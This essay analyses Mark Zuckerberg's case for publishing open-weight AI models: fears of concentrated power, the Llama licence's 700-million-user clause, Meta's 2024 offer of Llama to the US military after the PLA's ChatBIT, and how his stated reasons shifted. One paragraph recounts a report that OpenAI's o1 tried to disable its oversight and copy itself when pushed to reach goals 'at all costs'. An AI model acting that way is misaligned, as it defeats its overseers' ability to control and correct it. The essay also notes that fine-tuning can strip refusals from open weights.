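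Openness hasn't kept America ahead in the way Zuckerberg predicted, either. He warned that the US might lose its lead if development were closed, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept their best models closed and are still ahead, while Nolan notes that Meta's recent models have fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic. The leading open models are mostly Chinese, so Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month gap between open and closed models is a rough measure of America's lead over China. That is shorter than the six or eight months Zuckerberg hoped for. He could argue that the gap would be wider if American companies had shared more with one another, but Chinese developers could also have used whatever they shared, which might have narrowed it.

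These developments have strengthened one part of the 2024 letter. American start-ups and universities that want to run their own models now depend heavily on companies in China, which may stop publishing their best work whenever it suits them or their government. Meta did something similar when it kept Muse Spark closed after years of promoting Llama. Nolan reports that Meta now plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced released model. Whether that helps China depends on how far Muse Spark 1.2 is ahead of the models Chinese developers have already published, which Meta can test before the release.

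## The danger of one company holding the strongest AI

Zuckerberg's argument about espionage assumed that American companies would guard their models badly. He also saw a danger if one of them kept its model secure, because nobody else might then have anything to match it.

### What he told Fridman and Patel

Zuckerberg gave a mild version of this argument early in his June 2023 conversation on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said it would be good if many people could build state-of-the-art AI and "not just a small number of big companies". His reason was innovation, since students, hackers and start-ups would invent things and Meta would learn from them.

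Fridman later suggested that building superintelligence might make Zuckerberg the most powerful man in the world, and asked whether he worried that the power would corrupt him. Zuckerberg didn't say whether he worried, but answered that the world would not be best served if only a small number of organisations had such a system. He said that "unipolar advances", in which one party pulls far ahead, had tended to cause trouble in history.

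Zuckerberg's answer was sensible, because a promise to stay honest means little if power does corrupt people. But he did not commit to the remedy he had named. He also said he had not decided whether to publish a system close to superintelligence, which was the kind of system Fridman had asked about.

By April 2024 Zuckerberg was raising the subject himself. When Patel asked about smallpox, he said that a concentration of AI "has the potential to be as dangerous as it being widespread". He said he lay awake worrying more about "an untrustworthy actor having the super strong AI", such as a hostile government or an untrustworthy company, than about an AI system misbehaving. Patel asked if he meant that such an actor could overthrow the American government with a weapon nobody else had. "Or just cause a lot of mayhem," Zuckerberg said. He still held this view in August 2026, when, according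 to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he called one entity having too much control the biggest risk from AI.

Zuckerberg ranked the dangers this way because of a view of AI he had explained to Fridman. He said that in the human brain, the neocortex does the thinking but serves an older, more primitive part with simple impulses. A very intelligent AI might likewise be a tool with no will of its own, in which case what matters most is who holds it. If he is wrong and strong systems pursue their own aims, giving everyone a copy only increases the number of systems that might misbehave, without balancing one person's power against another's.

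He also told Fridman that society needs to govern how much autonomy AI systems get before it builds systems that make many of their own decisions. He pointed out that a computer virus does great harm without being intelligent. His call to govern autonomy is hard to reconcile with open release, because everyone who downloads a model decides how much autonomy to give it.

### How publication could keep a leader in check

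Zuckerberg told Patel that if AI spread widely, "all the different systems will be in check in a way". He did not explain how, but his example of a hacker from the future suggests an answer. A company whose AI was two years ahead would be in much the same position as that hacker. If everyone else had a model only four months behind, they could find and fix most of the same security holes themselves, leaving the leader far fewer to exploit. Customers would gain too, because the leader couldn't dictate terms to people who could get nearly the same thing elsewhere.

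Zuckerberg had made a broader comparison to Fridman, saying that companies and stock markets are already smarter than any one person and that society uses them productively as long as they balance one another. That is true, but they stay in balance largely because courts, regulators and voters constrain them. Competition also helps, and companies compete without publishing their most valuable work.

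Publishing a model also helps weaker developers without holding back the strongest one. Google can study Llama and copy whatever is useful, but Meta can't do the same with Google's closed models. An open release therefore narrows the gap only if it helps the followers more than the leader. The best publisher would be a company rich enough to build a nearly leading model but not in the lead, which describes Meta in 2024. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) reported that doubters thought Meta had come late to AI and wanted to open up the field by giving away a powerful model. They meant this as a criticism, but Zuckerberg's argument would need a company in that position, because a leader has little reason to give up its lead.

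How much a lead matters depends on the speed of progress. In his second interview, in April 2025, Patel described a belief common in the leading AI companies: once AI can do the work of software engineers and AI researchers, the first company to get there could match the progress from Llama 1 to Llama 4 in weeks or months. If the best open model is four months behind and the leader's AI speeds up its research tenfold, the gap amounts to 40 months of progress at the old pace. Publishing the second-best model would then do little to close it.

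Zuckerberg found the idea of such a leap "pretty compelling" but thought bottlenecks would slow it. Data centres need buildings, permits and electricity, and Meta's advertising team already had more good ideas than it had computing power or users to test them. If he is right, no company is likely to get dangerously far ahead, and open release has less to protect against. If he is wrong, the danger is much greater and an open release by a follower helps much less. Open release is most useful between these extremes, when a leader is pulling away slowly enough for others to keep up with some help.

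### What weights are worth without chips

Zuckerberg told Patel in 2024 that he likes to turn physical problems into software problems because many people can modify open code, but "not everyone is going to have a data center." A large model, however, requires a data center as well as code.

The main AI chip Meta was buying holds 80 gigabytes, so running one copy of the 810-gigabyte Llama 3.1 takes at least 11 chips, and in practice usually two servers with eight chips each. Meta expected to have 350,000 of these chips by the end of 2024, although it used many of them to choose posts and videos for its apps. Someone with 16 chips therefore has a model as good as Meta's but about 1/22,000 as many chips. If both search for security holes, Meta can search far more software in the same week.

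Smaller models reduce this problem. Zuckerberg estimated in 2025 that distillation could produce a model a tenth of the size of a big one with 90 or 95% of its intelligence. He offered no measurements, and the figure surely varies by task, but he was probably right that distillation can preserve much of a big model's ability, given how useful small distilled models have become.

A downloaded model also goes out of date. Its owner can adapt it, but building a better one takes data, researchers and a great deal of money. The Decoder's *Why Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg is willing to give away* mentions an estimate by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, that models could soon cost $5 billion to $10 billion to train and deploy. Most people who rely on open models must therefore wait for a rich company to publish the next one. In 2025 Zuckerberg worried that other companies might be publishing models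 only because Meta did, and might stop if Meta stopped. He said Android, Google's phone software, had started out open and become "more and more closed". His worry was reasonable, and it also applies to Meta, which could stop publishing its own models.

People without chips can still benefit by renting them. Any hosting company can run a published model, so a small firm that has a dispute with one host can take the same model to another, and the developer can't cut it off. The firm still depends on companies that own data centres, but it can choose among them.

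Openness does seem to have increased the number of developers. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that since 2023 the number of companies and groups making open-weight models has grown faster than the number making closed ones. It is harder to say how evenly power is spread among them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) studies this using download records from Hugging Face, which hosts more than two million models. One of its measures is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each developer's share of downloads and adds the squares. The index is 0.25 if four developers each have a quarter of the downloads, and rises to 0.52 if one has 70% and the other three have 10% each. The researchers call downloads the closest available proxy for use, but a student's download counts the same as a download by a company that will run a thousand copies. Downloads could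 also be spread evenly while a few companies owned nearly all the chips.

Even strong supporters of openness do not treat this argument as decisive. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists more competition, access for poorer regions and a wider say in how society governs AI among the benefits of open weights, but adds that these benefits alone do not settle whether a developer should release a particular model.

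### Other ways to spread power

Companies can let almost anyone pay to use a closed model. For a student with a laptop, this is often better than a download because it gives access to a leading model without needing the chips to run it. The provider stays in control, but customers can switch if several companies sell comparable models. They can't if one company is far ahead, which is the situation Zuckerberg feared. Governments could require a dominant provider to serve everyone on equal terms, as many did with telephone companies, but they would have to enforce the rule.

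Open weights and publicly funded chips work well together, because anyone can download the weights but running them takes computing power. A university with a thousand publicly funded chips could run and study dozens of copies of Llama. It could not rival a company with 350,000 chips unless the government spent on the scale of the big technology companies. A government that owns the chips also decides who may use them, which would not reassure someone who fears that the government will be the untrustworthy actor.

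Antitrust law can restrain the leading AI company directly, for example by stopping it from buying its rivals or tying up the supply of chips. But American law does not forbid a company to dominate a market by making a better product, and the courts are slow. When the Federal Trade Commission sued Meta in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, GPT-3 was a leading language model. The FTC lost at trial almost five years later, in November 2025. Antitrust law also does nothing about a foreign government's AI.

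*Beyond Monoliths* (2025) proposes combining many specialised models so that small developers can contribute without building one that does everything. It also points out that people gravitate towards a single do-everything product, which keeps good specialised models from finding users. This is a problem for open models too, because Meta could publish Llama and still put its own assistant at the top of Facebook and Messenger, where no start-up could put a rival.

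The blogger Jeremy Daly preferred limits on what powerful companies can do. In *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, he wrote that Zuckerberg offered a false choice between rule by an elite and distribution by Meta, and suggested independent audits, liability for harm and public money for research. These measures could restrain the leading company without giving powerful AI to anyone else, if governments are willing and able to enforce them.

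Unlike the other measures, an open-weight release is permanent. A company can withdraw paid access, and a new government can close a public data centre or drop a lawsuit, but nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded. This is the best reason to want open weights as insurance against a tyrant or an overbearing company, and also the reason a mistaken release is so serious.

### Strong defenders without a dominant company

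Zuckerberg's fear of concentration is hard to reconcile with his faith in strong defenders. In April 2024 he told Patel that good open source AI would create "a much more even and balanced playing field". About a minute later he claimed that attackers with weaker AI "will succeed less". If AI were spread evenly enough that nobody could dominate, defenders would lose the advantage over attackers that he was relying on.

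The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out the difficulty that month in *On Llama-3 and Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Zuckerberg*. He recalled Zuckerberg saying that only a company with Meta's resources could moderate content properly. Mowshowitz thought small communities often defended themselves well, but agreed that a target as attractive as Meta needs size and more expertise. He asked what would happen if the attackers "also have the resources of Meta where it counts".

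Zuckerberg's arguments are best reconciled by a world in which several large rivals each have much stronger AI than any small attacker, but none has much stronger AI than the other rivals. The table uses invented numbers for the strength of their AI.

| Situation | Strongest company | Nearest rival | Small attacker | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant company | 1,000 | 50 | 1 | Most small attacks fail, but nobody can check the leader |
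| Several large rivals | 100 | 80 | 1 | Most small attacks fail, and rivals can check the leader |
| Near equality | 2 | 2 | 1 | Nobody dominates, but small attacks often succeed |

The middle row fits the argument in Zuckerberg's July 2024 letter. Open weights would make the models similar, and the unequal supply of chips would keep small attackers weak. The two reasons are therefore consistent, but only if several assumptions about the large rivals are true.

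Large rivals can check one another only if they stay independent. Several American companies may check one another but not the American government, which could pressure all of them at once. The rivals must also protect people who can't protect themselves, and their greater strength may not work as a defence against a pandemic or on a hospital computer that nobody has updated. Some of the rivals may also be attackers. China's government could help check an American company that got too strong, but it is also one of the adversaries Zuckerberg wants protection from.

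The middle row, where several strong rivals already exist, doesn't depend on open weights either. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models closed and still compete hard with one another. Publishing a strong model could add another large rival, most likely a company or government with plenty of chips but no good model of its own. But it would also strengthen every small attacker who downloaded it. That could be worth accepting in the top row, because the world badly needs a second strong party. In the middle row, the release adds less protection and the attackers gain just as much. Zuckerberg's argument is therefore much more persuasive when one closed company is pulling away from everyone else than when three are close together.

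### Meta's interest in being open

Fridman's question about corruption was a fair one for Zuckerberg in particular. His shares carry ten votes each, so he controls a majority of the votes at Meta while owning a much smaller part of the company, and the other shareholders cannot overrule him. According to Nover's *Why Meta opened up*, Yann LeCun proposed releasing the first Llama openly, Meta's lawyers warned that criminals and foreign adversaries could use it and that regulators might object, and Zuckerberg sided with LeCun. His decision spread the technology, and he could decide differently about the next model. He did not suggest any limit on his own control in the Fridman interview or the Patel interviews.

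Apple and Google decide what apps may do on most of the world's phones. Zuckerberg said openly that he didn't want a few companies with closed AI models to have the same power over Meta. He told Patel in 2024 that Apple's and Google's fees annoyed him, but that he minded more when Apple refused to let Meta launch a feature. This concern explains why Meta builds its own models better than it explains why Meta publishes them, because a closed Llama would have freed Meta from OpenAI and Google just as well.

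The reasons for publishing Llama were mostly about money and staff. Meta had earlier published its server designs, and Zuckerberg said the company saved billions of dollars because suppliers adopted them as a standard. If outsiders found a way to run Llama 10% more cheaply, Meta might save billions again. Nover adds that openness helped Meta attract researchers, particularly academics, who are used to publishing their work. David Evan Harris, a former Meta research manager, told Nover that it also got "a lot of people to do free labor for Meta".

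Meta could afford to give Llama away because it makes its money from advertising. Fortune (2025) quotes Zuckerberg as saying that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue" as it would for companies that sell access to closed models. If AI models become cheap, OpenAI loses income, while Meta pays less for something it needs. Meta released its AI models, where it was behind its competitors, but did not publish the code of Instagram, a strong business that makes money.

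When Patel asked if he would publish a completely safe model that had cost $10 billion, Zuckerberg said, "As long as it's helping us then yeah." He added that the decision would be trickier if the model became more of a product in itself. By 2026, Meta was building models to keep and charge for, according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg's 6500-word vision*.

### The 700-million-user clause

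Meta does not offer its models to every company on the same terms. Under the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, companies with more than 700 million monthly users must request a licence, which Meta "may grant" or refuse. Fortune (2023) called Llama 2's version of this rule an "ironic off note" beside the altruistic tone of the launch.

Zuckerberg told Patel in 2024 that Llama's licence had a limit because Meta wanted a share of the revenue if Microsoft or Amazon sold access to the model. Meta had already made such deals for Llama 2 with nearly all the big cloud companies. In 2025 Patel pointed out that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had called such a limit silly and promised an open model without one. Zuckerberg replied that Meta had spent billions and had "basically pioneered" open language models, so the largest companies could at least talk to Meta first. He said Meta would have to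 reconsider the licence if it ever put companies off using Llama.

The clause is reasonable as a business term and barely affects small firms. The licence counts users only in the month before a model's release, so a start-up that later grows past 700 million users does not need permission for the version it already has. But the clause goes further than Zuckerberg's reason for it, because it covers companies that want to use Llama in their own products as well as those that resell it. In 2025 he named Apple as a company that should come and talk to Meta. The licence gave Meta a say over Apple similar to Apple's say over what Meta builds, which he had complained about.

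The clause also fits poorly with his fear of concentration. If one AI company got far ahead, the companies best able to use Llama to compete with it would be other giants with plenty of chips, which are the ones that need Meta's permission. The rule depends on how many users a company has, not how strong its AI is, so in 2023 it covered Apple, which had no leading language model, but not Anthropic, which had one. Llama 2's ban on using it to improve other language models was worse in this respect, because it stopped others from using Llama to catch up. By 2025 the licence allowed such training if the new model's name began with "Llama".

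Harris told Nover that the limit's only enforcement was "the threat of lawsuit", which might deter Google or TikTok but not criminals or hostile governments. The limit therefore restrained some of the large companies that the reconciliation relies on, but had little effect on the people those companies are supposed to defend against. Meta has dropped the limit from the terms of its paid online service, according to ConductAtlas' *Meta — Llama API Terms of Service* (2026), but those terms do not cover downloaded weights.

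### What his interest does to the argument

Zuckerberg's business interests are a good reason to discount claims that listeners have to take on trust, such as his assurances that he would withhold a dangerous model and that large companies don't mind the licence. Listeners can assess without trusting him whether a single dominant AI would be dangerous, because the truth of that claim doesn't depend on who makes it. His opponents have business interests too, since OpenAI and Anthropic earn money by selling access to closed models.

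While Meta was behind, nobody could easily tell whether Zuckerberg was acting from fear of concentrated power or for profit, because both were reasons to publish. Llama never gave Meta the lead, which would have made the motives easier to distinguish. With the lead, Zuckerberg would have had less reason to share the model if he mainly wanted to weaken competitors, but more reason if he mainly feared concentration and sharing was safe, because Meta would then have been the company with too much power.

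## The offer of Llama to the US military in November 2024

In November 2024 Meta allowed American defence and intelligence agencies to use Llama, which its terms of use had previously forbidden. It defended the decision mainly by appealing to American leadership in AI, whereas most of the safety arguments Zuckerberg had made in interviews applied to people in any country.

The first public hint of the offer came on 30 October 2024, when Zuckerberg told investors in Meta's *Third Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2024) that the company was helping businesses adopt Llama and was now also "working with the public sector to adopt Llama across the US government". He did not mention the armed forces, and went straight on to the training of Llama 4.

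### ChatBIT

Two days later, Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported for Reuters that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, had built a military tool on an early version of Llama. Their source was a June 2024 paper by six researchers at three institutions, two of which belong to the PLA's main research body, the Academy of Military Science. The researchers designed the tool, ChatBIT, to process intelligence and answer military questions, and hoped to use it later for strategic planning, training simulations and command decisions.

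The researchers made ChatBIT by fine-tuning Llama on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) describes how they compared it with Vicuna-13B, a general assistant that other researchers had made from a Llama model of the same size. When asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT described it accurately and Vicuna got it wrong. ChatBIT also scored higher on two standard measures of translation and summarising. But a model fine-tuned on military text ought to beat a general one on military questions, so the comparison is poor evidence that ChatBIT would help an army. The researchers did not say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service.

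Accounts differ on which Llama model the PLA's researchers used to build ChatBIT. Pomfret and Pang call it Llama 2 13B but date its release to February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama. Sunny Cheung also connects it with Llama 2 but cites the research paper that introduced the first version. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* calls it Llama-13B, which fits the first version. The first version is the most likely, which would mean the researchers used the research-only model that leaked in early 2023.

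ChatBIT was one of several cases. Researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, while a second AI system made the moment-to-moment adjustments. In one simulation, this raised the score for successful jamming by roughly 25 to 31%. Researchers at NORINCO, an arms manufacturer under US sanctions, explored using Llama 2 to control simulated troops. Police in the city of Yueqing were studying similar models for summarising incidents and deciding which to deal with first. These were all research projects, and none shows that Chinese forces were using Llama in the field.

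Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any PLA use was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at the company, doubted that the researchers had achieved much, because 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. Her doubt was reasonable, but the comparison was a poor reason for it, because fine-tuning needs far less data than the original training, which Meta had already done.

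*Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* (Meyer, 2024) quotes a better answer from Meta. The company called the alleged role of one outdated American model irrelevant because China was investing more than $1 trillion to overtake the US, and Chinese companies were releasing open models at least as fast as American ones. The strong Chinese models of the next two years supported the second point. But Meta understated the number of its models involved by saying "one", since Reuters had also reported AVIC's work with Llama 2.

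### The ban and the exception

Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, which comes with the model's licence, prohibits using Llama to help with activities that carry a risk of death or bodily harm. These include "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" and anything covered by US arms export rules. Meta kept the same ban for Llama 3.

On 4 November, three days after the Reuters report, Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, announced that the company was making Llama available to US agencies working on defence and national security, and to the companies that support them. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* named 14 partners, among them Amazon, Microsoft, Palantir, Anduril and Lockheed Martin. Some of the work was mundane, such as Oracle's use of Llama to combine aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster. Scale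 AI, a company in which Meta had invested, was fine-tuning Llama for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities", which is much closer to what the ban seems to have been meant to prevent.

Meta kept the ban. The Deccan Herald described the decision as an exception to the policy, and Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, from the following year, still forbids military use. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a government agency or partner whose intended use is prohibited can email the company, which considers requests case by case. Clegg's post set no specific conditions for military users beyond a general call to use AI ethically and in line with international law.

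Meyer thought it unlikely that the announcement was damage control, even though it came so soon after the Reuters report, since nobody assembles that many partnerships in a couple of days. Zuckerberg's remark to investors also came before the report, and Lockheed Martin (2024) said on the day of Clegg's post that more than 40,000 of its employees were already using a tool with Llama in it. The report may still have affected how Meta presented the decision. Two people with knowledge of the company told the Deccan Herald's source that executives already feared harsh regulation of open AI, and that the news from China had increased that fear.

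A Meta spokesperson said the offer would extend to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, America's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. In September 2025, Meta added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union (*Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, 2025). But Meta's ordinary terms give companies based in the EU no right to build with the Llama models that handle images as well as text, so a European defence body could get permission for something that a European start-up could not.

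### Clegg's case for an American standard

Clegg expected open models to improve and spread until a worldwide standard emerged, as had happened with Linux and Android, "whether the United States engages or not". Manufacturing, finance and infrastructure would then come to rely on it. China was investing heavily in its own open models, so he thought America and other democracies should want an American model to become the standard, and that use by the US government, including the military, would help.

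Clegg's examples do not support him very well. A Finnish student started Linux, but this does not seem to give Finland power over the countries that use it. Android has given Google influence, but much of that comes from the app store and services that Google keeps closed. When the US government restricted the Chinese phone maker Huawei in 2019, Huawei lost Google's apps on new phones but could still use Android's open code. A country that wants lasting control over a standard may do better to keep an important part of it closed, which Clegg was not recommending.

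Language models are also easier to replace than operating systems. A program written for Android has to be rewritten for another system, while many programs that use a language model only send it text and read the reply. Firms that have fine-tuned a model or built their tests around it have some extra work to do when they switch. But a company that chose Llama in 2024 could move to a Chinese model a year later, when good ones were available. Clegg was right that China would compete hard, though the winner's position looks less permanent than he suggested.

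It is also unclear how much military customers would help Llama become a worldwide standard. According to the Deccan Herald, people had downloaded Meta's models more than 350 million times by August 2024, so a few agencies and contractors would add little to the total. Their approval might reassure a cautious bank, but it might also put off a developer in a country that distrusts the American military.

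Most of Zuckerberg's earlier reasons didn't depend on which country won the AI race. If outsiders find faults in a published model, users in every country can get a safer model, whoever published it. If a hospital can use AI to find security holes in its systems, the developer's nationality matters only if the developer has tampered with the model. For Clegg, an equally open and safe Chinese model would still be a defeat, because China would have set the standard. He also wanted the US to "retain its technological edge", whereas Zuckerberg had warned about any one party getting far ahead. The two positions are compatible if the American lead is small, but Clegg did not say how large an edge he had in mind.

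He connected the national argument with safety in places. He wrote that language models could strengthen America's cyber defences and track terrorist financing, and that open source software had helped to identify security vulnerabilities. He also wanted the eventual standard to rest on "openness, transparency and accountability". That wording was awkward for Meta because the Open Source Initiative had published its definition of open source AI a week earlier, and Llama did not meet it. Meyer counted 13 uses of "open source" in the post and read it mainly as an attempt to establish Meta's version of the term.

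### Who obeys a licence

Meta's ban had failed to stop the PLA's researchers, and Sunny Cheung called the licence restrictions "paper tigers". Meta had no good way to enforce the ban because it cannot see how people use a downloaded model. It learned of this breach because the researchers had published a paper. It could have sued them, but it would probably have needed a Chinese court to rule against China's own military.

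Lockheed Martin, by contrast, has government contracts to lose and good reason to follow a licence even when nobody is checking. If a use counted as military, the ban could keep Lockheed from using a model that the PLA was using without permission. The best defence of Meta's decision is that the exception removed this disadvantage for contractors who follow the rules and gave nothing new to users who break them, since they already had the weights. The disadvantage was probably small, because the contractors could also buy other companies' models.

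The same problem limits what Meta can promise about its approved users. Clegg endorsed "responsible and ethical uses", but Meta cannot see what an American agency does with Llama on its own machines any more than it can see what a Chinese institute does. Meta would have to rely on the agency's rules and on whatever Congress, the courts or the press found out.

In Washington, the Reuters report about ChatBIT prompted demands for stronger controls than a licence. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, said it showed the need for export controls to keep American AI "out of China's hands". Export controls could work where the licence failed, because they would restrain Meta, which obeys American law, before it published a model. They could not affect the Llama models already in China. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, doubted that the US could keep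 China out at all, given how closely the two countries' best scientists work together. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, titled its post on the report *China's Military Is Using Meta's AI. So What?* (2024).

Other critics objected more to the American military's use of Llama than to China's. The Deccan Herald recalled that employees of Microsoft, Google and Amazon had protested against their companies' defence contracts. When Meta extended the offer to more allies in 2025, Social Media Today complained that people had gone too quickly from treating Facebook as a channel for foreign manipulation to using its technology to power the army. By then, Meta was also working with Anduril on headsets for soldiers. These objections have little to do with open weights, since they would apply equally if Meta had sold the Pentagon a closed model.

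### Agreements in 2025 and 2026

Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025 to help it develop AI for important national security work. All four sold access to closed models. Meta was not among them, but it had smaller projects with the military, including a pilot with the Army's Combined Arms Support Command that combined AI with augmented and virtual reality.

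Meta had more success with civilian government. On 22 September 2025 the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for federal agencies, announced an arrangement to support the use of Llama across the government. MeriTalk explained that Llama was free, so there was no price to negotiate and the agency concentrated on checking that it met federal requirements. Meta stressed in *Accelerating AI Adoption Across the Federal Government* (2025) that agencies would keep full control of sensitive data. This control is a security benefit of open weights, but it is not among Zuckerberg's four reasons.

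In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to use AI on its classified networks. Noury (2026), in *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*, lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, but not Meta. The Pentagon wanted open models and turned to Nvidia and Reflection AI, a start-up that had not yet released one, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that open source improved safety and security, much as Zuckerberg had.

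Anthropic was missing because it had refused to allow unrestricted use of its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In March the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Anthropic could refuse because the Pentagon needed its cooperation, and a developer gives up that leverage when it publishes its weights. Meta could write the same limits into a licence, but an agency that already had Llama could fine-tune away the model's refusals and keep using it. For someone who fears that a government could not be trusted with powerful AI, this is a disadvantage of open release.

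By June 2026, US officials were asking to review Meta's models because of growing concern about security and safety, according to Moon (2026) in *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*. Two months later, Meta released Muse Glimmer under the standard Apache 2.0 licence, which Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed as an improvement on the "janky" Llama licences. Apache 2.0 has no list of forbidden uses, so it allows both the Pentagon and the PLA to use Muse Glimmer without an exception.

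## How his reasons changed after the military offer

Zuckerberg left most of the public defence of the military offer to Nick Clegg, who wanted an American model to become the world's standard. Over the next six months he gave long interviews to Joe Rogan, Dwarkesh Patel and Ben Thompson of Stratechery without mentioning the offer. But he talked more about China and American success, and by the end of April 2025 he had stopped giving most of his older safety reasons.

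### The three interviews compared

| Reason | Before November 2024 | Rogan, January 2025 | Patel, April 2025 | Stratechery, spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders find a model's faults | Fridman interview, July 2024 letter | No | Only as feedback on quality | No |
| Strong defenders beat small attackers | First Patel interview, July 2024 letter | In part | No | No |
| Companies cannot keep secrets from China | July 2024 letter | Yes | No | No |
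| One party far ahead is a danger | Fridman and first Patel interviews | Yes | No | No |
| America should stay ahead | July 2024 letter, Bloomberg interview | Yes | Yes | No |
| Foreign models carry foreign values | None known | Yes, briefly | Yes | No |
| A foreign model might plant flaws in code | None known | No | Yes | No |
| Others might stop publishing if Meta did | None known | No | Yes | No |
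| Developers need freedom from a provider's rules | July 2024 letter | Only about Apple's phones | In passing | Yes, the main reason |

Zuckerberg may have left out some reasons only because nobody asked for them. Thompson heard about Patel's interview just before his own and referred readers to it for details of Meta's models. Patel pressed Zuckerberg about hackers and smallpox in 2024 but asked nothing about criminals or terrorists a year later.

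Zuckerberg did have a chance to argue that open models were safer when Patel asked how the government should approach AI if it became as powerful as they expected, but he talked about moderating social media instead. Earlier he had listed the doubts people raised when Meta began publishing models, including whether an open model could be "safe and trustworthy", and said Meta's teams had done much of the hard work of answering them. He seemed to think Meta had already won the argument about safety.

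Speaking to Stratechery, Zuckerberg made a business case about giving developers control. He said Meta would sell access to Llama roughly at cost, mainly so that developers had one version they could rely on, because some outside hosts had introduced bugs when they first ran Llama 4. Meta had also talked to other companies about sharing the cost of training, but the talks had produced nothing so far, and some of those companies had started building their own models. He expected training runs to need gigawatt-sized data centres within a couple of years and predicted "consolidation", with fewer companies training the largest models. He discussed this only as a question of cost, although in April 2024 he had said that concentrated AI could be as dangerous as widespread AI.

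### What he told Rogan

Zuckerberg repeated most of his earlier safety case to Rogan. When Rogan hoped that the right people would control AI "when it becomes God", Zuckerberg replied that it would be God only if one company or government controlled it. He said a person with the world's only computer and internet connection would have inhuman power, but would lose that advantage once everyone had them. In Speak's machine transcript, he says the best protection against AI getting out of control is to have it "pretty equally distributed".

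He also compared AI to guns, which people keep partly for defence, and said nobody would want one person to have them all. In 2024 he had told Patel that he expected attackers to fail because the defenders' AI would be stronger. The gun argument is weaker, because two people with equally good guns can still shoot each other. He told Rogan that the newest reasoning models needed a lot of computing power, and wondered how much a phone could do compared with a data centre. That could have explained why defenders would be stronger, but he didn't connect it to defence.

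Rogan thought people were more afraid of AI acting on its own than of unequal access. He brought up a report that OpenAI's o1 model had tried to disable its oversight and copy itself when testers told it to reach its goals "at all costs". Zuckerberg had not heard of the report. He said the result depended on the goal and developers needed to be careful about guardrails. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can choose the goal and remove the guardrails, so his advice is sensible only for a company running a closed model.

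The newer argument came about twenty minutes later, when they were discussing Meta's troubles with governments. Zuckerberg had complained earlier that Biden administration officials cursed at his staff over posts about vaccines, and that the European Union had fined technology companies more than $30 billion, which he called almost a tariff. He wanted Washington to defend American companies abroad and was optimistic about Donald Trump, who "just wants America to win". Returning to AI, he said that if everyone would be using one open model, Americans should want it to be American.

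His example was a very good model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released. This was presumably V3, which came out in late December, since R1 was not out yet. He said that the model wouldn't offer any negative opinion of Xi Jinping and that it denied the Tiananmen Square massacre had happened. He was asking his own government for help at the time, and having a Chinese competitor gave him a good reason to ask.

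### Values and hidden flaws

By April, Patel had heard Zuckerberg say that the standard should form around American models, but he doubted that there would be a standard. Patel said that someone who built an app around DeepSeek could easily switch it to Llama 4, and that Llama's own design had changed from one generation to the next. He was disputing the kind of lock-in that Clegg had predicted. Zuckerberg asked what Patel meant, then gave a reason that doesn't depend on lock-in. He said that models "encode values and ways of thinking about the world".

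Zuckerberg told a story about an early version of Llama that Meta had translated into French, or possibly another language. French people said it sounded like an American who had learned French. The grammar was fine, but its perspective on the world seemed slightly American. He said Meta had also tested some Chinese models and found certain values in them that "a light fine-tune" would not change.

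Zuckerberg was less worried about mathematics, since a model is unlikely to convey an ideology while solving an equation. Computer code worried him more, because a model with ties to another government might write code with weaknesses that that government's intelligence agencies could exploit later. In the future, people might use a foreign model to secure their systems, then discover that everything is vulnerable in a way that only the other country understands.

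Zuckerberg wasn't telling developers to avoid Chinese models. He liked the idea of distilling several models into one, for example by taking image handling from Llama and coding from a model that was better at it. He called distilling a foreign model's general language ability "quite fraught", because the new model would also pick up its values. But he was fairly confident that developers could safely distil such a model's reasoning if they kept to subjects with checkable answers, filtered the code for security problems and had experts test the result.

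This is reasonable for mathematics, where people only want a correct answer. It is less reassuring for code, because a program can pass its tests and still have a hidden security hole. Filters can catch familiar mistakes, such as passing user input straight to a database, but they are less likely to catch a flaw that a skilled spy has designed to look innocent.

### What tests of DeepSeek found

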